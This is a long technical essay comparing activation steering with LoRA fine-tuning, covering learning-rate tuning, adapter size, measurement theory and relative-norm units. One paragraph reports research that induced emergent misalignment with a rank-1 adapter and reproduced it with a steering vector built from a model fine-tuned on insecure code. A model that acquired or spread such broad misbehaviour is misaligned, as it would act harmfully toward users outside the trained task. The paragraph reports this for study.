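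The starting values also matter. If A starts at zero and B is random, the reverse of the usual arrangement, the best learning rate hardly depends on rank, even with a constant multiplier. In most of the models, this rate also matched the best one for full fine-tuning. The tenfold ratio that Thinking Machines measured therefore depends on how LoRA is set up.

These rules help a developer find a learning rate that gives a low loss or a high score. Following them doesn't make two adapters equally strong, because adapters can reach the same loss after changing the model by different amounts.

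### LoRA variants and untuned learning rates

Researchers have proposed dozens of modifications of LoRA, often reporting large improvements over the original. Comparing these variants helps test what can be learned from using equal settings, since the methods are closely related and share the same controls. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on them. Of these, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one considered the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

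They then compared nine LoRA variants with ordinary LoRA, trying learning rates across three orders of magnitude. On Qwen3 0.6B, with rank 128 and batches of 64, the ten methods' best mathematics scores, averaged over three runs, were within 0.84 percentage points of one another. The learning rates that produced these scores differed by a factor of up to 18. When they tested four of the variants on models with up to 13 billion parameters, the gaps at the same rank were less than two points.

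One of the variants, PiSSA, initializes A and B from the strongest components of the original weight matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. On Gemma 3 1B, again with batches of 64, which method looked better depended on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy | PiSSA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

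A study that used only a learning rate of 0.0002 would show PiSSA three points ahead, and one that used only 0.0011 would show it more than four points behind. The two methods' peak scores are almost equal, at 20.5 and 20.7 per cent.

Lee and colleagues attribute the different optimal learning rates to the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots the minimum. At the start of training on Qwen3, the highest curvature was about ten times higher for PiSSA than for ordinary LoRA, and the best learning rate was ten times lower. The two ratios were less close for two other variants, which had up to 100 times the curvature of ordinary LoRA and needed a learning rate 18 times lower.

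He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 training runs covering 20 variants. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B at eight learning rates and tested it on GSM8K. At the lowest rate, 0.000001, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1 per cent and ordinary LoRA scored 52.8. At 0.0001, the best variant scored 75.59 and ordinary LoRA scored 75.51. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so it makes progress at learning rates where ordinary LoRA makes very little. Its 11-point lead at the lowest rate therefore came mostly from getting further in training at a learning rate that suited it but not ordinary LoRA.

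Some differences remain after tuning. Lee and colleagues cite another variant, LoRA-One, whose developers reported an advantage of about two points after a thorough search of learning rates. The study by He and colleagues used a single random seed, so its 0.08-point gap is too small to rank the two methods. Both studies compared scores on the trained task but not losses in other capabilities, which could differ even between variants with equal peak accuracy.

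### How much a very small adapter can do

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRAs matched full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, so a low rank does not imply a small effect. The estimate of one bit per answer may explain this result. At that rate, training on about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 LoRA on every layer of this model has three million parameters, more than enough to store them.

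*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further with TinyLoRA. The method splits each weight matrix into components and keeps only the strongest few. Fixed random matrices determine how these components can mix, and training adjusts only a short list of numbers that multiply the random matrices. Several layers can share the same numbers, so the list can be as short as one number. Changing any of the numbers alters every weight matrix that uses it, so an adapter with few trained parameters can modify a large part of the model.

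Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and averaged over three seeds, so a poorly tuned rate probably does not explain the differences between sizes. Supervised training at the same sizes reached only 83 and 84 per cent, and it worked best with at least a million parameters. The effect of a given adapter size therefore depended on the kind of training.

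The gain also depends on the test. In a second series of experiments, with harder training problems, the untrained model already scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters added only 3.6 points. The same adapter raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2. The adapter therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which trains about 586 million times as many parameters.

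These results may not carry over to other tasks or models. All the tests were mathematical, and Llama models improved less, barely at all with fewer than five trained parameters. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that the model already has the knowledge it needs and training only changes how it responds, for instance by making its solutions longer. Adding facts the model has never seen would presumably require more capacity.

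Small adapters can affect behavior as well as mathematics. The rank-1 set-up in *An Emergent Mirage* comes from earlier work that used a rank-1 adapter to produce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example begins to behave badly in unrelated situations. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, studied this effect in Qwen3.5 27B fine-tuned on insecure code. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and added the difference to the original model as a steering vector. A low-rank version of this difference captured much of the harmful effect.

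### Two cases from audio and image models

Two further examples come from research on other kinds of generative model. LoRA has the same controls in those models, but the examples do not show how language models behave.

In *A Quantized Native Runtime for On-Device Semantic Audio Generation*, Spanio and Rodà (2026) trained LoRAs to make music from the audio model Stable Audio 3 suggest tastes such as sweet or sour, as a comparison for steering. They first trained two adapters, one for each taste, with rank 8 and 800 steps. An independent measure did not confirm the intended change at any setting of either adapter. They report the same result for a larger adapter with rank 32 and three times as many steps, so the increases produced no clear additional effect. However, the experiment changed rank and steps together, and the paper gives no separate figures for the larger adapter.

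In the second case, Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, trained the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate a style of painting. After training a LoRA, a developer can still multiply BA by another number to strengthen or weaken it. Wu and Summa did this with ordinary LoRA, which divides BA by r, and with rsLoRA, a variant that divides it by √r. They chose the multipliers so that the total factor in front of BA was the same for both.

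Aligning the factors did not give reliable control over style. As the total factor for rsLoRA increased to 1.25, the pictures moved closer to the target style. At 1.50, the measured shift in style fell from 0.035 to 0.027, while measured structural damage to the picture rose from 0.377 to 0.489. The adapter was changing the model more but producing less of the intended effect. Equal factors also don't guarantee equal changes to the weights, because the matrices B and A that the two methods learn can differ in size.

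## Why equal settings do not mean equal strength

A coefficient of 2 and a run of 200 training steps each pick out one modified model, but neither number shows how strong the modification is. A team could simply agree to treat the two settings as equal and compare the methods on that basis. There is a short argument against doing so:

1. A developer can relabel a method's control with any increasing function, and the method stays the same.
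2. Relabelling one method's control changes which settings of two methods count as equal.
3. A meaningful claim about the methods must stay true, or stay false, when someone relabels a control.

If this is right, the claim that steering reduces capability more than fine-tuning does "at equal strength" has no definite meaning unless strength refers to something both methods share.

### Relabelling a control

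A method with one control produces an ordered list of models, one for each setting. With a fixed vector, layer and choice of token positions, steering starts from the unmodified model at α = 0 and adds a longer vector at each higher setting. Suppose a developer reports u = α² instead of α. The model at α = 2 is now labelled u = 4, and the one at α = 4 is labelled u = 16. The models' order, behaviour and capability loss stay the same. Rescaling the steering vector is a simpler relabelling of the same kind.

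Researchers also relabel controls deliberately. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) steered models at different layers and put the results on a standard scale. For each layer, it found the widest range of coefficients around zero in which the model's average answer moved steadily in one direction on two value-judgment tasks. It took 11 values from this range and relabelled them from −1 to 1. If the range ended at 8 in one layer and at 40 in another, both coefficients would become 1. The new label is a reasonable measure of dose because it gives a position along a range. But other tasks might have produced other ranges, and two models at label 1 may not have changed by the same amount.

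Suppose that steering produces an effect of 10 percentage points per unit of α, and fine-tuning produces an effect of 10 points per 50 steps. Suppose also that an effect of E points lowers capability by E²/200 points under steering and by E²/400 points under fine-tuning. Steering at α = 2 then has an effect of 20 points and lowers capability by 2 points. Which method appears to reduce capability more depends on how many training steps the team treats as equal to α = 2.

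| Steps treated as equal to α = 2 | Cost of steering | Cost of fine-tuning | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 4 | Steering is cheaper |
| 141 | 2 | 2 | The methods cost the same |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | Fine-tuning is cheaper |

The rows differ only in how many fine-tuning steps are treated as equal to one unit of steering coefficient, and nothing about either setting justifies choosing one conversion over another.

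Equal measurements stay equal when the unit changes for both. Two planks that are equally long in inches are also equally long in centimetres, because both measurements are lengths. Steering coefficients and training steps are different quantities, so a developer can change the unit of one without changing the other, and equal settings may then become unequal.

Coefficients are not directly comparable even between steering methods. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) searched for the coefficient that best balanced steering strength with coherence for each of four methods. The best value for contrastive activation addition (Panickssery et al.) was consistently 1. For the other three methods, it was 20 on most models and 2 on Gemma 7B. Comparing all four at α = 1 would therefore run three of them at a twentieth of their best coefficient on most models.

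### Which claims survive a change of scale

The requirement that claims hold under relabelling comes from measurement theory. Stevens (1946) wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* in response to a British committee's seven-year debate over whether human sensation could be measured. He proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without spoiling their use. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) used this idea to define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. The table lists the types of scale that matter here.

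| Scale | Permitted change | Example | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | One mineral is harder than another |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | One rise in temperature was twice another |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Weight | One object is twice as heavy as another |
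| Absolute | None | Number of people in a room | The room contains seven people |

Suppes and Zinnes illustrate the definition with the weather. If the maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today, the ratio of today's maximum to yesterday's is 1.10. In Celsius, the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3 and the ratio is 1.15, so the claim that the ratio is 1.10 is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the maximum temperatures on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the rises are 19 and 20 degrees, and their ratio is 0.95 in either scale.

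Stevens identifies a scale's type by asking how its values can be transformed and still serve their purpose. The type of α therefore depends on what it is used for. It works as a ratio scale for calculating the length of the added vector, because one can change the unit but cannot square the numbers. If the purpose is only to rank models from least to most steered, any increasing function of α will do, so α works as an ordinal scale. Neither use makes α a scale of strength in a sense that also applies to fine-tuning.

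One might object that the argument allows too many relabellings because some scales are natural. Nobody can choose a different unit for 200 training steps, which is why Suppes and Zinnes treat counting as an absolute scale. A vector's length also has a true zero.

The objection is correct about these quantities, but the argument holds even if their scales can barely be changed. Suppose we can change only the unit of α and can't rescale the number of steps at all. A developer can still halve the length of the steering vector, so that the same intervention requires α = 4 instead of α = 2. The rule that coefficient 2 equals 200 steps then selects a different steered model, which may reverse the result of the comparison.

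Even two absolute scales may measure unrelated things. A LoRA rank of 8 and a run of 8 steps are both counts, so no change of unit can make them unequal, but their equality gives no information about the strength of either intervention. Suppes and Zinnes concede that this kind of invariance may be necessary for meaningfulness but not sufficient.

A more radical objection is to the requirement itself. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, Dimensional Analysis*, points out that an author can rewrite any unambiguous statement that fails the test so that it passes, by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. "Steering degrades the model less than fine-tuning at equal settings" might become "steering with α = 2 and a vector of length 5 at layer 16 degrades the model less than fine-tuning for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001". Rescaling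 the vector does not change whether the longer statement is true, because the length and the coefficient change together.

Dzhafarov's point shows that a comparison at stated settings can be meaningful. But the claim rewritten with those settings is about two particular models, and it contains no reason for pairing them. Suppes and Zinnes similarly remark that specifying Fahrenheit makes a claim about a ratio of temperatures true or false, but that the claim then describes the weather relative to an arbitrary unit.

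### Compute and data as common units

Steering and fine-tuning both use training examples and computation, and changing the units of α does not change how many examples were used to compute a steering vector. If a developer has 1,000 examples or one hour on a graphics processor and wants to know which method achieves more with them, equal budgets are the right basis for comparison.

Interventions with the same budget can still differ in strength. Once a developer has built a steering vector, raising α from 1 to 100 needs no more data and practically no more computation, so the same budget covers every strength from no visible effect to incoherent text. Fine-tuning uses computation at every step, but changing only the learning rate can produce a very different model on the same budget, as Lee and colleagues' experiments showed.

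The size of the change inside the model or the shift in its output probabilities could also serve as a common unit. Xenos and colleagues write that their α, a fraction of the activation's own length, means the same thing at every layer and in every model. α would still need an extension to cover LoRA.

### Why the cost-effect curve survives

The cost-effect curve shows how much capability a model loses when a method produces a given effect. Each setting s contributes one point, (E(s), C(s)), where E is the effect and C is the capability loss. Renaming a setting changes neither coordinate, so the curve stays the same. In the numerical example, at an effect of 20, steering reduces capability by 2 points and fine-tuning reduces it by 1, whatever the settings are called.

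The curves can show which method loses less capability for the same effect, or which has the larger effect for the same capability loss. Within a limit of 2 points of capability loss, steering reaches an effect of 20 and fine-tuning about 28. Raj takes the second approach when he asks how far steering can shift a behaviour within such a limit. Neither approach requires converting steering coefficients into fine-tuning steps.

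A curve depends on the method and on everything the researcher holds fixed. Raj first selects a layer for its effect on the behaviour and then varies only the coefficient, so another layer might have produced the same effect more efficiently. Fine-tuning involves more such choices, and each combination of data, rank, batch size and learning rate can have its own curve. A general claim that one method is more efficient than another is about each method's most efficient curve, which a study can only approximate by trying many combinations.

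Steering and fine-tuning share the same measure of effect, so applying the same increasing function to their final scores leaves equal effects equal. However, it can change the shape of the curves and whether one effect is twice as large as another.

Two methods that have equal average scores can have unequal averages once the individual scores are transformed. Stevens notes that the mean of transformed scores is guaranteed to equal the transformed mean only when the transformation is linear. Suppose one method gives the target answer a probability of 0.60 on each of two questions, and another gives it 0.99 and 0.21. The average probability is 0.60 in both cases. But if a researcher converts each probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the averages are 0.41 and 1.64. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure of effect before they can call two effects equal.

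The effect of steering can also peak and then decline as the coefficient increases, as trait ratings did in Bas and Novak's study while coherence kept falling. Two coefficients, one on either side of the peak, can then produce the same effect, but the larger one does more damage. No order-preserving rescaling of the coefficient can remove the peak. A fair comparison has to use the smaller coefficient, unless the aim is to study what happens when developers steer too hard.

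### Separating efficiency from dose

Suppose the team in the example has tested only α = 2 and 200 steps. The steered model scores 20 on effect and 2 on harm, and the fine-tuned model scores 40 on effect and 4 on harm. If the team looks only at harm, steering seems to do half as much.

The gap of 2 points combines two differences. Fine-tuning has a different cost-effect curve from steering, and the team has also pushed it to a larger effect. If C_S and C_F are the costs of steering and fine-tuning at a given effect, then

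C_F(40) − C_S(20) = [C_F(20) − C_S(20)] + [C_F(40) − C_F(20)]

The first bracket compares the methods at the same effect, so it measures efficiency. It equals 1 − 2 = −1, which favours fine-tuning. The second bracket is the increase from pushing fine-tuning from an effect of 20 to an effect of 40, which is 4 − 1 = +3. The observed gap of +2 is the sum of −1 from efficiency and +3 from dose, so fine-tuning looks worse only because the team applied more of it.

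The size of each part depends on the effect at which the team matches the methods. The team could also compare them at an effect of 40, where steering would lose 8 points.

| Effect used for matching | Part due to efficiency | Part due to dose | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 4 − 1 = +3 | +2 |
| 40 | 4 − 8 = −4 | 8 − 2 = +6 | +2 |

Fine-tuning is more efficient at both effects because its curve lies below steering's at every effect above zero. Curves can also cross. If fine-tuning lost E/10 points instead, steering would lose fewer points below an effect of 20 and fine-tuning would lose fewer above it, so neither method would be more efficient at every effect.

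The team could not have calculated this split from its two measurements, because many curves fit a degradation of 4 points at an effect of 40. If degradation grows with the square of the effect, fine-tuning causes 1 point of degradation at an effect of 20. If it grows in proportion to the effect, fine-tuning causes 2 points, the same as steering. If it grows with the square root, fine-tuning causes about 2.8 points and steering is more efficient. The team needs measurements at several settings, or at least one where both methods have the same effect.

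*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that steering models through individual features severely reduced their capabilities. The paper acknowledges that it tested only one steering strength, so it could not tell whether weaker steering would have changed the behaviour while preserving more of the models' accuracy and coherence.

Some comparisons at a single setting are still conclusive. If the fine-tuned model had reached an effect of 40 with a side effect of only 1.5, it would have beaten the steered model on both counts, however the settings were labelled. In the truthfulness experiment in *Don't Lose Focus*, LoRA did worse than steering on both counts, so the steered model was better than that particular fine-tuned model. But a LoRA trained with another learning rate or for another number of steps might achieve the same effect with a smaller side effect.

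### Potency and maximal effect

Pharmacologists face a similar problem when they compare drugs, because ten milligrams of one drug may do as much as a thousand of another. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines *potency* as the dose that produces an effect of a given size, compared with a standard reference, so a more potent drug needs a smaller dose. IUPAC separately defines *efficacy* as the maximum response a drug can produce.

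The Merck Veterinary Manual's *Log-concentration vs response curves* shows that potency and maximal effect can vary independently. It compares three drugs by the concentration at which each reaches half of its own maximal effect. Two have the same maximal effect, but one reaches half of it at a concentration of 10 and the other at 100, so the first is ten times as potent. The third drug also reaches half of its maximal effect at 10, so it is as potent as the first by this measure. But its maximal effect is lower, so no amount of it can produce the first drug's full effect.

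With steering, a developer can raise potency by making the vector longer. Maximal effect doesn't depend on how the settings are labeled, since it is the largest effect the method reaches at any setting. Neither property measures efficiency, because a method can be potent and have a large maximal effect but still destroy more capability than another method at every effect size both can reach.

Pinto uses a similar distinction to study how steering changes between contexts. A potency shift is a sideways movement of the response curve, and Pinto separately measures whether the output is still coherent at a given dose. He warns against measuring the change by the ratio of two responses at one dose, because the ratio depends on which dose the researcher picks. The difference between the midpoints of two curves describes the curves as a whole.

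For example, suppose the effect at setting d is 100 × d/(d + m), where m is the setting that gives half the maximum effect of 100.

| Setting d | Effect if m = 10 | Effect if m = 20 | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 1.1 |

The first intervention looks almost twice as effective as the second when both are set to 1, but barely more effective when both are set to 100. Yet the second always has to be set exactly twice as high to produce the same effect.

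Comparing interventions at half their maximum effect can mislead when those maximums differ. *Steering Under Compression* compares capability at the coefficient where the effect reaches a fixed fraction of its extreme value in the same run, starting with one half. This works well if the extremes are similar. But if steering could reach an effect of at most 40 and fine-tuning at most 80, the halfway points would be 20 and 40, the same unequal effects that made fine-tuning look worse in the numerical example.

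### When a single conversion rate exists

*Analysis of drug combinations* describes comparing drugs with curved responses by finding the amount of each that produces the same effect. The ratio of these amounts is the relative potency. Dinse and Umbach (2013), in *Quantifying Relative Potency in Dose-Response Studies*, trace the idea to dilution assays, where a laboratory compares a substance with a diluted sample of it. If the sample is five times weaker, it takes five times as much to produce any given effect. Likewise, if two steering vectors have the same direction but one is a fifth as long, the shorter one needs five times the coefficient to produce any given effect, whatever the prompt or behaviour.

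A constant ratio has a simple graphical form. Multiplying a dose by 5 adds log 5 to its logarithm, so the two response curves have the same shape on a logarithmic dose axis and one lies a fixed distance to the side of the other. Pharmacologists call such curves parallel. *Point and interval estimation in the combination of bioassay results* treats the case where both curves are straight lines on this axis. If the effects of the standard and the test substance are a_S + b log d_S and a_T + b log d_T, then equal effects require

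log d_S − log d_T = (a_T − a_S)/b

The effect does not appear on the right-hand side, so one conversion rate applies at every level. If the slopes are b_S and b_T instead, the difference becomes

log d_S − log d_T = E(1/b_S − 1/b_T) + a_T/b_T − a_S/b_S

and the rate now changes with the effect E.

*Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* calls parallel curves a "central but rare case". For the standard family of S-shaped curves, the ratio between equivalent doses of two drugs is constant only if the drugs have the same maximal effect and their curves are equally steep. *Is Mixtures' Additivity Supported by Empirical Data?* reports that this ratio varied with the size of the response for two fluorinated chemicals in zebrafish embryos. Toxicologists usually apply a constant ratio even when the curves show that it is inappropriate, according to *Characterizing non-constant relative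 potency* (2011).

Steering and fine-tuning are not dilutions of each other, so there is no general reason to expect their curves to be parallel. The numerical example had a constant rate of 50 steps per unit of α only because it assumed that both effects grow in proportion to the setting. A LoRA's effect may instead grow slowly at first, because its matrix B begins at zero. Suppose the effect equals the number of steps squared, divided by 1,000, which still gives 40 after 200 steps.

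| Effect | Coefficient α | Training steps | Steps per unit of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 141 | 71 |
| 40 | 4 | 200 | 50 |

If a team measured the rate at an effect of 40 and then applied it to α = 1, it would train for 50 steps and get an effect of 2.5, a quarter of the effect of steering. The cost-effect curve avoids this error because fine-tuning has a cost of 1 point at an effect of 20 whether it takes 100 steps or 141 to reach that effect.

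A varying rate also makes predictions inconsistent when developers combine the methods. Loewe additivity, a common rule for predicting the joint effect of two drugs, converts the dose of one drug into an equivalent dose of the other and adds the two doses. *Additive Dose Response Models* proves that the prediction depends on which drug is converted unless equivalent doses are proportional. With the figures in the table, α = 1 and 100 steps each have an effect of 10. Converting the steps into a coefficient gives a total of α = 2 and a predicted joint effect of 20, but converting the coefficient into steps gives a total of 200 steps and a predicted effect of 40.

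### Three kinds of incommensurability

Two controls may be incommensurable only because nobody has agreed on a conversion, even though one exists. For steering vectors with the same direction but different lengths, reporting the lengths supplies the conversion. In the original numerical example, 50 steps match one unit of α at every level of effect. The team doesn't know this rate but can find it with a single calibration experiment.

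Converting between a steering coefficient α and a number of fine-tuning steps is harder when the conversion varies with the size of the effect or with the behaviour. At α = 1, Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector had a clear effect, while their sycophancy vector had almost none. A number of training steps that matches α = 1 on corrigibility may therefore be far from matching it on sycophancy. Researchers can still measure a separate conversion for each behaviour and effect size, but these conversions only show which settings produce equal effects and don't provide a general unit of strength.

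In some cases no conversion exists because one method cannot produce the other's effect. Both methods start from the unmodified model, where the effect is zero, so their ranges often overlap for small effects. The weaker method has no equivalent setting for effects larger than its maximum. For example, if fine-tuning halved the length of replies, no coefficient in *Steering Under Compression* could match it, because the models there began to return empty replies well before steering halved the length.

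The ranges may also not overlap at all, for example if one method moves the behaviour in the wrong direction or does not move it. A limit on capability loss can also prevent overlap. Raj permits α = 0 so that the unsteered model remains available when no other coefficient is both useful and within the limit. In that case, steering has no effect to match within the limit, however small an effect the developer wants.

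## The size of the internal change as a shared unit

Steering and fine-tuning both affect what a model writes by changing its activations, so the size of that change could serve as a shared unit of strength. A team could run the original and modified models on the same text and measure how much their residual streams differ, instead of using the coefficient or the number of steps.

### Relative norm

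Because the same movement matters more in a short stream than in a long one, researchers who want a comparable figure divide it by the length of the stream. For steering, this gives the relative norm:

relative norm = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and ‖h‖ is the typical length of the residual stream at the steered layer. A vector of length 5 with a coefficient of 4 has a relative norm of 0.2 in a stream of length 100. Making the vector longer and the coefficient proportionally smaller leaves this number unchanged, so relative norm removes the most arbitrary feature of α, its dependence on the vector's length.

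Xenos and colleagues consider relative norm the control that is comparable across layers and models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports an experiment in steering five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed raw coefficient, the effect grew steadily with model size. But one unit of the coefficient added a vector between 12 and 27 per cent as long as the stream, with no regular relation to model size. After the researchers switched to relative norm and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend with model size.

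The switch to relative norm only partly explains why the trend lost significance. The trend also lost significance when the researchers kept the raw units and the fixed layer but measured the effect by comparing the probability of words for the target concept with that of words for a control concept.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of how models answer moral questions framed in terms of rules or outcomes, Shi (2026) makes the bolder claim that the relative norm is the "operative variable". Shi steered Qwen2.5 7B with a vector of length 1 and α = 60. The stream was about 430 long, so the relative norm was 0.14. In Llama 3.1 8B, α = 2 gave the same ratio. Shi's evidence for the claim is that both models showed the same qualitative effects.

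The result shows that coefficients thirty times apart can have similar effects in different models. However, Shi gives the size of the steering effects only for Qwen and reports just one coefficient for Llama. A ratio of 0.07 or 0.28 might have produced the same qualitative effects.

### Testing relative norm across models

*Steering Under Compression* allows a stricter test because it lists the stream's norm and the coefficients at which four models' output stayed intact. Every vector has norm 1, so the relative norm is α divided by the stream's norm. The paper does not report this ratio, and the values below are calculated from its figures. The last two columns show the most that replies shortened before the output collapsed.

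| Model | Largest intact α | Relative norm | Greatest shortening | Relative norm at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 0.15 | 15% | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4 | 0.38 | 27% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 200 | 0.50 | 12% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.85 | 30% | 0.64 |

The four models break down at different relative norms, so relative norm does not measure the same strength in each. Dividing by the stream's length does help, since it shrinks the spread in their limits from fifty-fold to about six-fold. But setting every model to a relative norm of 0.5 would leave Llama's output intact, take Gemma to its limit and push Qwen to more than three times its last safe value. The gaps between the tested coefficients cannot explain all of this spread. Qwen was already failing at α = 60, a relative norm of 0.22, while Llama was still intact at 0.85, so their limits differ at least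 3.8-fold.

Equal relative norms did not give equal effects either. Mistral's and Gemma's replies shortened most at almost the same relative norm, but Mistral's became 27 per cent shorter and Gemma's only 12 per cent. Qwen's replies shortened slightly more than Gemma's at less than a quarter of the relative norm. These percentages are rough.

The truthfulness experiments by Xenos and colleagues give more support to relative norm as a shared unit. The best value for difference-of-means steering was 0.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.6 in Qwen3 8B and 0.4 in Gemma 2 9B, so it varied by less than a factor of two. For individual concepts within the Llama model, though, the best value ranged from 0.1 to 1. Some of that range may be noise, because the method hardly worked for some concepts.

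In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, adding a vector with the same norm as the residual stream also had a larger effect in late layers than in middle ones. Even with one layer and strength chosen for all concepts together, the average effect in Qwen3 8B, measured as a difference in log-probability, was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract ideas. The paper acknowledges that relative norm "does not guarantee equal functional dose across models".

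Shi found that the direction of the effect could change with the layer. With α = 60 throughout, one vector raised Qwen's average score for "acceptable" on one group of questions by 0.9 at layer 6 and lowered it by 3.0 at layer 9. A change in the stream's length could make the same push stronger or weaker but could not reverse its effect. The exact figures need some caution, because the main results give a shift of +2.0 for this group but the layer comparison gives −1.1 at layer 10, apparently with the same set-up.

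Relative norm might fail as a shared unit because it ignores direction. A random vector usually has less effect than a steering vector of the same length. The angle between the added vector and the residual stream also matters. Adding a vector half as long as the stream turns the stream by about 27 degrees if the two are perpendicular. If they point the same way, the addition only makes the stream longer, and the rescaling before the next layer cancels that change.

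The second reason is that a few numbers can account for most of a stream's length. If all 4,096 numbers in a stream have size 1, its length is 64. Changing one of them to 600 raises the length to about 603. A relative norm of 0.1 then means adding a vector of length 60 instead of 6.4, even though the other 4,095 numbers still have a combined length of only about 64. *Steering Under Compression* cites earlier work that found such outliers in language models. They might help explain why Qwen tolerates so little steering relative to its long stream, but the study did not test this.

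### One class-mean contrast as the unit

Researchers can also measure a steering push against differences that occur naturally in the model. *FearCaut-Qwen* takes the average activation for frightening scenes, subtracts the average for neutral scenes, and uses the length of the difference, the class-mean contrast, as its unit. Setting α = 1 then moves an activation by the distance between the two averages, which in that model is about a seventh of the stream's length.

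Interventions that are equally strong when measured in contrasts can differ in relative norm. The difference between concept sentences and neutral ones was 12 per cent of the stream's length in one of the Qwen3 models and 27 per cent in another. If a team pushes both models by one contrast, the relative norms therefore differ by more than a factor of two, and equalising the relative norms makes the number of contrasts differ by the same factor.

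The contrast also does not equalise effects within one model. *FearCaut-Qwen* asked the model to name the emotion in a picture and accepted a steering strength only if the model could still do the task reasonably well. Half a contrast of fear passed this test. It raised the share of "fear" answers from 5 to 13 per cent on one set of pictures and by 46 percentage points on another. Sadness failed the test at every strength tried. With any positive coefficient, including half a contrast, the model answered "sadness" at least 98 per cent of the time.

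The length of the unit also depends on the examples. Comparing frightening scenes with happy ones instead of neutral ones would give a different contrast, and Bas and Novak found that the raw difference shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Measuring the change from fine-tuning

Relative norm as defined above contains α, so a fine-tuned model needs a more general version. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, define a suitable quantity:

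δh = h_FT − h_base

For the same input, h_base is the original model's activation and h_FT is the fine-tuned model's. Adding their difference, δh = h_FT − h_base, to the original activation reproduces the fine-tuned one. Dividing the length of δh by the length of h_base gives a relative norm for any kind of fine-tuning.

This relative norm varies from token to token, so a team has to average it, and the result depends on the averaging method. Suppose a LoRA shifts one token in ten by a distance of 20 and doesn't shift the rest. The average shift is 2, but the root mean square, which gives large shifts more weight, is 6.3. A steering vector would need a length of 2 to match the LoRA on the first measure and 6.3 on the second. If the team averages the shifts as vectors before taking the length, shifts in opposite directions cancel, and the result may be close to zero.

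The team also has to choose the layer at which to measure the change. Steering at layer 16 changes nothing before that layer, whereas a LoRA on every layer changes the residual stream from the first layer and adds to the change at each later one. Two interventions that match at layer 16 may therefore differ considerably at layer 24.

### One formula for steering and fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues go further than writing steering and LoRA as changes to one formula. They also describe the effects with one family of curves. With a multiplier on each change, a layer's output is

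(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

ΔW is a finished change to the weight matrix, as in LoRA, and Δb is a change to the bias, as in steering. A direct weight update can include both. In the experiments, each intervention has a single multiplier, m.

The researchers trained an adapter and then scaled its weight change, ΔW, by this multiplier, so m = 1 gives the adapter as trained and m = 2 gives twice the weight change. Doubling m is not the same as doubling the number of training steps, because training for twice as long would usually produce a different ΔW instead of doubling the first one.

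To measure the results, Xu and colleagues pair each prompt with two written answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Let P₊ be the probability of the answer that shows the target concept and P₋ the probability of its opposite. They assume that each is the product of two independent factors, the model's preference between the concepts and its ability to produce a valid answer at all, which they call utility. This gives two scores:

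preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

If P₊ is 0.03 and P₋ is 0.01, preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.20 and utility falls to −4.60. Both written answers have become less likely, but the favourable one's probability has fallen proportionally less.

Utility is a narrower measure than capability cost. It depends only on the two written answers, so it also falls if the model moves to a different but equally good review.

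The theory behind the curves assumes that normal activations lie in or near a limited region, the activation manifold, and that later layers handle activations poorly outside it. Increasing m moves an activation along a straight line that eventually leaves the region. A decay function describes how well the rest of the model can still process the activation:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−k)

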